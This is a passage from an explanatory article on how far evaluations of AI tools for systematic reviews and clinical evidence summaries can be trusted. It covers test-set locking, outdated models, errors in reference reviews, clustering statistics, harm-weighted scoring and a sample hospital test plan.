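The researchers trained a model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. The researchers acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. They trained only one model family, at one size, and tested stated probabilities rather than prose. Before relying on such training for medical summaries, a developer would have to show that it also brings "reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce" closer to the reviewers' ratings, on sets of questions where the share of treatments that work isn't one half.

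## How far an evaluation's own results can be trusted

The evaluations described so far are studies too, so they can be biased, imprecise or out of date in much the same ways as the trials in a systematic review. Most also use published reviews as the answer key, and published reviews contain mistakes. Both problems limit how far these results can be relied on to choose a tool.

### Safeguards that studies rarely report

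In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, June 2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies that tested language models on parts of a systematic review. The studies contained 440 separate tests, and in 439 of them the researchers did not report locking the test set before adjusting their prompts.

Locking a test set means not using it until the prompt and settings are final. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 50 eligible studies, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will find about 48 of the 50 on average, by luck. A team that reports only this prompt will claim a sensitivity of 96%, though users can expect 90%.

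Some teams may have locked their test sets without mentioning it. Lai and colleagues gave the studies' reporting an average score of 0.52, where 1 is complete, but only 0.12 for protocol information and 0.30 for model details. In 65% of the tests, researchers nevertheless claimed that the model beat a comparator. In 48%, they claimed some readiness for practical use, almost always with qualifications.

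Locking also can't prevent leakage through the model's training data.

### Old models and old scores

By the time a medical evaluation is published, the model it tested is often more than a year old. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. They measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a record to the record's publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in the second quarter of 2026.

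Randomized trials lagged further behind model releases than most other study designs did. The median lag was 21 months for trials and 3 months for preprints. Sixty-two percent of the trials named a discontinued model family. The 22 trials that named a current family lagged no more than other studies, so the slowness of trials doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Half of the trials that named a model didn't specify its version.

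The software read only titles and abstracts, so some of those trials may give the model version in the full text. It also grouped "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so a 2026 abstract that says only "ChatGPT" may be counted as testing a much older model than it did. But the lag also widened, though more slowly, among records that named a model family still in development.

An old score describes one product on one date. Later versions may do worse, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that some newer models overgeneralized more than their predecessors. Old evaluations are more useful as a guide to which errors to test for. Their comparisons may also stay valid longer than their scores. For example, all the systems tested in SciConBench did worse when they couldn't open the published review, and that is worth checking in any new tool. Paywalls and unpublished trials will also remain obstacles for later models.

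### Errors in the answer key

A published review starts to go out of date as soon as its search ends. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews and looked for new evidence that would substantially change a main result or affect clinical decisions. The median review lasted 5.5 years before such evidence appeared, but 23% lasted less than two years, and 7% were already out of date on publication. A tool that correctly reports the new evidence will lose marks for disagreeing with the review. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the tool to studies from before the review's last search, or by updating the search before testing.

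Reviews also contain wrong numbers. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked the data from 10,386 trials in 201 reviews of side effects and couldn't reproduce them for 17% of the trials. Two-thirds of the 829 meta-analyses included at least one such trial, although most of the reviews reported that two people had extracted the data. One meta-analysis listed 482 patients with heart failure in a trial's treatment group, but the trial had reported 68. The 482 were the patients who had stopped treatment because of toxicity.

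About 30% of these discrepancies were ambiguous, usually because the review had not defined the outcome clearly, so some may not have been mistakes. Xu and colleagues corrected 288 meta-analyses that had no ambiguous data. The direction of the effect changed in 10 of them (3.5%) and its statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). Side effects are often rare, so one miscounted patient can change the result a great deal. Errors may matter less for other outcomes. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison of three reviews of the same eight studies. When one review was taken as correct, the error rate in the other two was between 8% and 42%, but the pooled relative risks differed by only 0.01 to 0.05.

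Separate teams reviewing the same topic often disagree. *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (Useem, Brennan and colleagues, 2015) compared 40 pairs of cardiovascular meta-analyses. The results conflicted in 15 pairs (37.5%). Of these, seven differed in statistical significance, five in the direction of the effect, and three in the size of the effect by at least a factor of two. Only 129 of the 344 trials were included in both meta-analyses of a pair.

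Those figures probably overstate how much reviews of identical questions disagree. The reviews in a pair could be up to five years apart, and some of the matches were loose. For example, a review of a single herbal medicine was paired with a review of traditional Chinese patent medicine.

In a stricter test, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*) gave two experienced reviewers the eligibility criteria and full-text articles from ten published reviews and had them redo the first meta-analysis in each without seeing the original result. In eight of the ten, the new estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Only one differed in direction or statistical significance. After the team investigated the discrepancies and corrected its own mistakes, the number with a difference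 of more than 10% fell to five, and none differed in direction or significance.

Ten reviews are a small sample, and Hamilton and colleagues could use only well-reported ones. But much of the difference from the 40 pairs is probably because the replicators didn't have to choose the question or find the articles. A tool that is given the studies therefore needs a different human benchmark from one that has to search for them.

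A tool that agrees with one review on every question is suspicious, because a second team of experts would disagree with that review on some of them. The tool may have had access to the review. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formally proves a related point. If a question has several legitimate answers and the evaluator accepts only one, a model's score will depend partly on which answer the evaluator happened to pick. Using two independent reviews as references would reduce this problem.

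### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When a tool and a review disagree, the evaluator should find out why before lowering the tool's score. Hamilton and colleagues investigated 27 discrepancies in extracted data between a published review and its replication. Nine were trivial differences between software packages, seven came from reading values off graphs, and seven came from vague rules in the published review. Three were the original reviewers' mistakes, and one remained unexplained. None was clearly the replicators' mistake, so an evaluator who assumed the published review was correct would have wrongly blamed the replicators.

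*Effectiveness of stop smoking interventions among adults*, a protocol for comparing reviews, uses a sequence of checks developed by Jadad and colleagues. An evaluator could adapt it like this:

1. Check that the tool and the review make the same claim about the same people, outcome and length of follow-up.
2. Compare their lists of studies. If the lists differ, find out whether the cause is the search date, the eligibility criteria or the search itself.
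3. If the lists match, compare the extracted numbers with the original trial reports.
4. If the numbers match, compare the methods of pooling and then the interpretation.
5. Record whether the tool was wrong, the review was wrong, both were defensible, or nobody could tell.

The adjudicators shouldn't know which answer came from the tool. In the replication study, the reviewers changed 10 of 13 disputed eligibility decisions after seeing the original ones. Many of these changes corrected real mistakes or missing information, but people may also defer to an answer because it was published.

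Adjudicating only the disagreements can't lower a tool's score, so the evaluator should check some of the agreements too. Suppose a tool agrees with the reviews on 80 of 100 findings. Adjudicators decide that it was wrong on 11 of the other 20, right on 5 and defensible on 4, which raises its score from 80% to 89%. They then check 20 of the 80 agreements and find one where the tool and the review made the same mistake. That suggests about four such mistakes among the 80, so a better estimate of the score is 85%.

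### How much information a thousand claims contain

An evaluator who checks 10 claims in each of 100 summaries has 1,000 results, but they aren't independent. If a tool misreads a trial's population, several claims in that summary may be wrong together. The intraclass correlation measures how alike claims from the same summary are, from 0 (no more alike than claims from different summaries) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). The design effect shows how much this reduces the information:

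$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of claims per summary and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. With 10 claims per summary and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 1,000 claims therefore carry as much information as about 357 independent ones (1,000 ÷ 2.8). If the sources support 90% of the claims, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the evaluator ignores the clustering.

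The same 1,000 claims are worth more if they come from more summaries:

| Summaries | Claims checked in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4.8 | 208 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.2 | 833 |

If claims within the same summary have a correlation of 0.2, 100 summaries can never provide the equivalent of more than 500 independent claims, however many claims each summary contains. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and a pilot can provide a real estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

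The usual correction for clustering still gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Testing two tools on the same questions makes the comparison more precise with little extra effort. Miller recommends calculating the difference in score for each question, then averaging the differences. If the two tools' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the comparison.

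### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run each question several times. Adding new questions usually improves precision more. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model.

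Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of runs per question:

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

The first fraction is the variation between runs of the same question divided by the variation between questions, which was about 0.28 in the paper's data. The second is the cost of preparing a question divided by the cost of one more answer. A computer marked the paper's answers, but in a test of AI summaries, the cost of an answer includes the time someone spends checking it. If a question takes four hours to prepare and an answer takes one hour to check, the formula gives 1.06, so one run is enough. If each question needs a new reference answer that takes 40 hours to prepare, the formula gives 3.3, or about three runs. Summaries may vary more between runs than code does, so an evaluator should measure the first fraction in a pilot of two or three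 runs.

Repeating a question is useful for catching rare, serious errors. If a tool gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it. Ten runs have about a 65% chance of catching it at least once, so it makes sense to save the repetitions for high-risk questions.

Repeating an LLM judge's rating adds very little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings. Variation between repeated ratings can still affect a ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the uncertainty from rerunning the judge was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

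The wording of a question can also affect the results. In MedEvidence, for example, an extra instruction hurt DeepSeek V3's performance. An evaluator should word questions as real users would, test a few rewordings on some of them, and report the range of scores. Testing with a vendor's carefully tuned prompt is fair only if the staff will use that prompt too.

### A good average with a dangerous error in it

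Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, give a real example of a misleading summary score. In one test of screening, the model Gemma 7B was 96.2% accurate on 4,496 records but found none of the 172 relevant studies. Llama 3.1 8B was 91.8% accurate but found 82 of them, with 281 false alarms. If a missed study counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Gemma's errors total 1,720 points and Llama's total 1,181. Llama has the lower total whenever a missed study counts more than about 3.4 times as much as a false alarm.

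The weight is a judgment, but leaving it out treats the two errors as equally bad. Madeyski and colleagues found five papers that claimed workload savings, and none of them assigned a weight to missed studies.

Averages of several scores have the same weakness. Suppose two invented tools each answer 150 clinical questions, with 10 claims per answer:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the relevant trials | 95% | 88% |
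| Faithfulness to the sources | 98% | 96% |
| Handling of missing evidence | 91% | 84% |
| Correct level of certainty | 92% | 88% |
| Average | 94% | 89% |
| Answers with a dangerous error | 3 | 0 |

In three answers, tool A wrote that the supplement is safe with blood thinners, although its sources reported serious bleeding. These 3 claims out of 1,500 lower its faithfulness score by only 0.2 percentage points. Tool A still has the best percentage on every measure in the table, so a buyer who sees only the average will choose it.

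It helps to weight errors by harm. Tool A makes 30 unfaithful claims, 3 of them dangerous, and tool B makes 60, all minor. If a minor error deducts 1 point and a dangerous one deducts 100, tool A loses 327 points and tool B loses 60. But a tool can still offset a dangerous error in a weighted total with enough small improvements. It is safer to count dangerous errors separately and disqualify a tool because of them, much as critical flaws determine the rating in AMSTAR 2.

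A tool that makes no dangerous errors in a test may still make them in use. With none in 150 independent questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 questions with no dangerous errors. The difference between tool A's three errors and tool B's none could also be due to chance, so this test alone wouldn't establish that tool B is safer.

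### A test plan for a hospital or journal

A hospital that wants a tool to answer its clinicians' questions about treatments has to choose its own pass mark, because RAISE doesn't set one. It should write down the whole evaluation plan before anyone sees any of the tool's answers.

The hospital collects 150 real questions from its clinicians, on different topics and in their original words. They should include questions about treatments with serious harms, questions where the evidence is very uncertain, and some where registries list unpublished trials. Where possible, the reference answers come from reviews published after the models' training data ends, with updated searches. Only a separate set of 30 questions is used to choose prompts and settings.

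For a human comparison, a clinical librarian and a clinician together answer a random 50 of the questions. They have the same databases, journal subscriptions and word limit as the tools, and a realistic time limit, such as an hour per question. They record how long they take. Assessors see all the answers in the same format and score them without knowing who or what wrote them.

The hospital should also test clinicians working with the tool, since they will use it that way in practice. It could randomly assign clinicians to answer questions with or without the tool. Such tests are scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues found only one randomized evaluation among 222 studies, and only nine studies that reported time or workload.

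**Scores and thresholds.** The pass marks below are illustrations, and each hospital would have to decide how much error it can accept.

| Score | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Weighted recall, with recall of trials that report harms shown separately | At most 10 points below the human comparator |
| Faithfulness | Share of claims that the sources support | Whole confidence interval above 95% |
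| Missing evidence | Share of known unpublished trials that the answer flags | At least as high as the human comparator |
| Certainty | Overstated and understated findings, counted separately | At most 5% overstated by two or more levels |
| Dangerous errors | Answers that could seriously harm a patient if a clinician acted on them | None in 150 |

Accounting for clustering can change whether a tool passes. If the sources support 96% of a tool's 1,500 claims, a confidence interval that ignores clustering starts just above the 95% threshold, so the tool passes. Applying the design effect of 2.8 lowers the start of the interval to 94.3%, and the tool fails.

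An LLM judge can check the claims first, with people reviewing every claim it flags and a sample of those it passes. Two clinicians rate the possible harm of each error, and adjudicators trace disagreements with the reference answers as described above. If a tool refuses to answer a question, the hospital should count that question as one that needs a person, because dropping it would make the tool look better. Madeyski and colleagues recommend the same treatment for records that a model fails to classify.

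A journal that wants summaries of its own accepted papers can use a simpler version of the evaluation. The journal supplies the papers, so it doesn't need to test the search. Coverage becomes the share of each paper's key facts that the summary conveys, and the summary is compared with one an editor writes from the same paper to the same length.

The result applies only to the version tested, with its settings and its access to journals, so the hospital should record all of these with the date. It should ask the supplier for notice of any change to the model or the search, and repeat part of the test after each change. Comparing the old and new versions on the same questions makes a decline easier to detect. The hospital must keep the questions private, or a later model may learn the answers, and it should add some new ones each time in case the others leak. Suppliers may also change a product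 without telling anyone, so a short test every few months is worthwhile.
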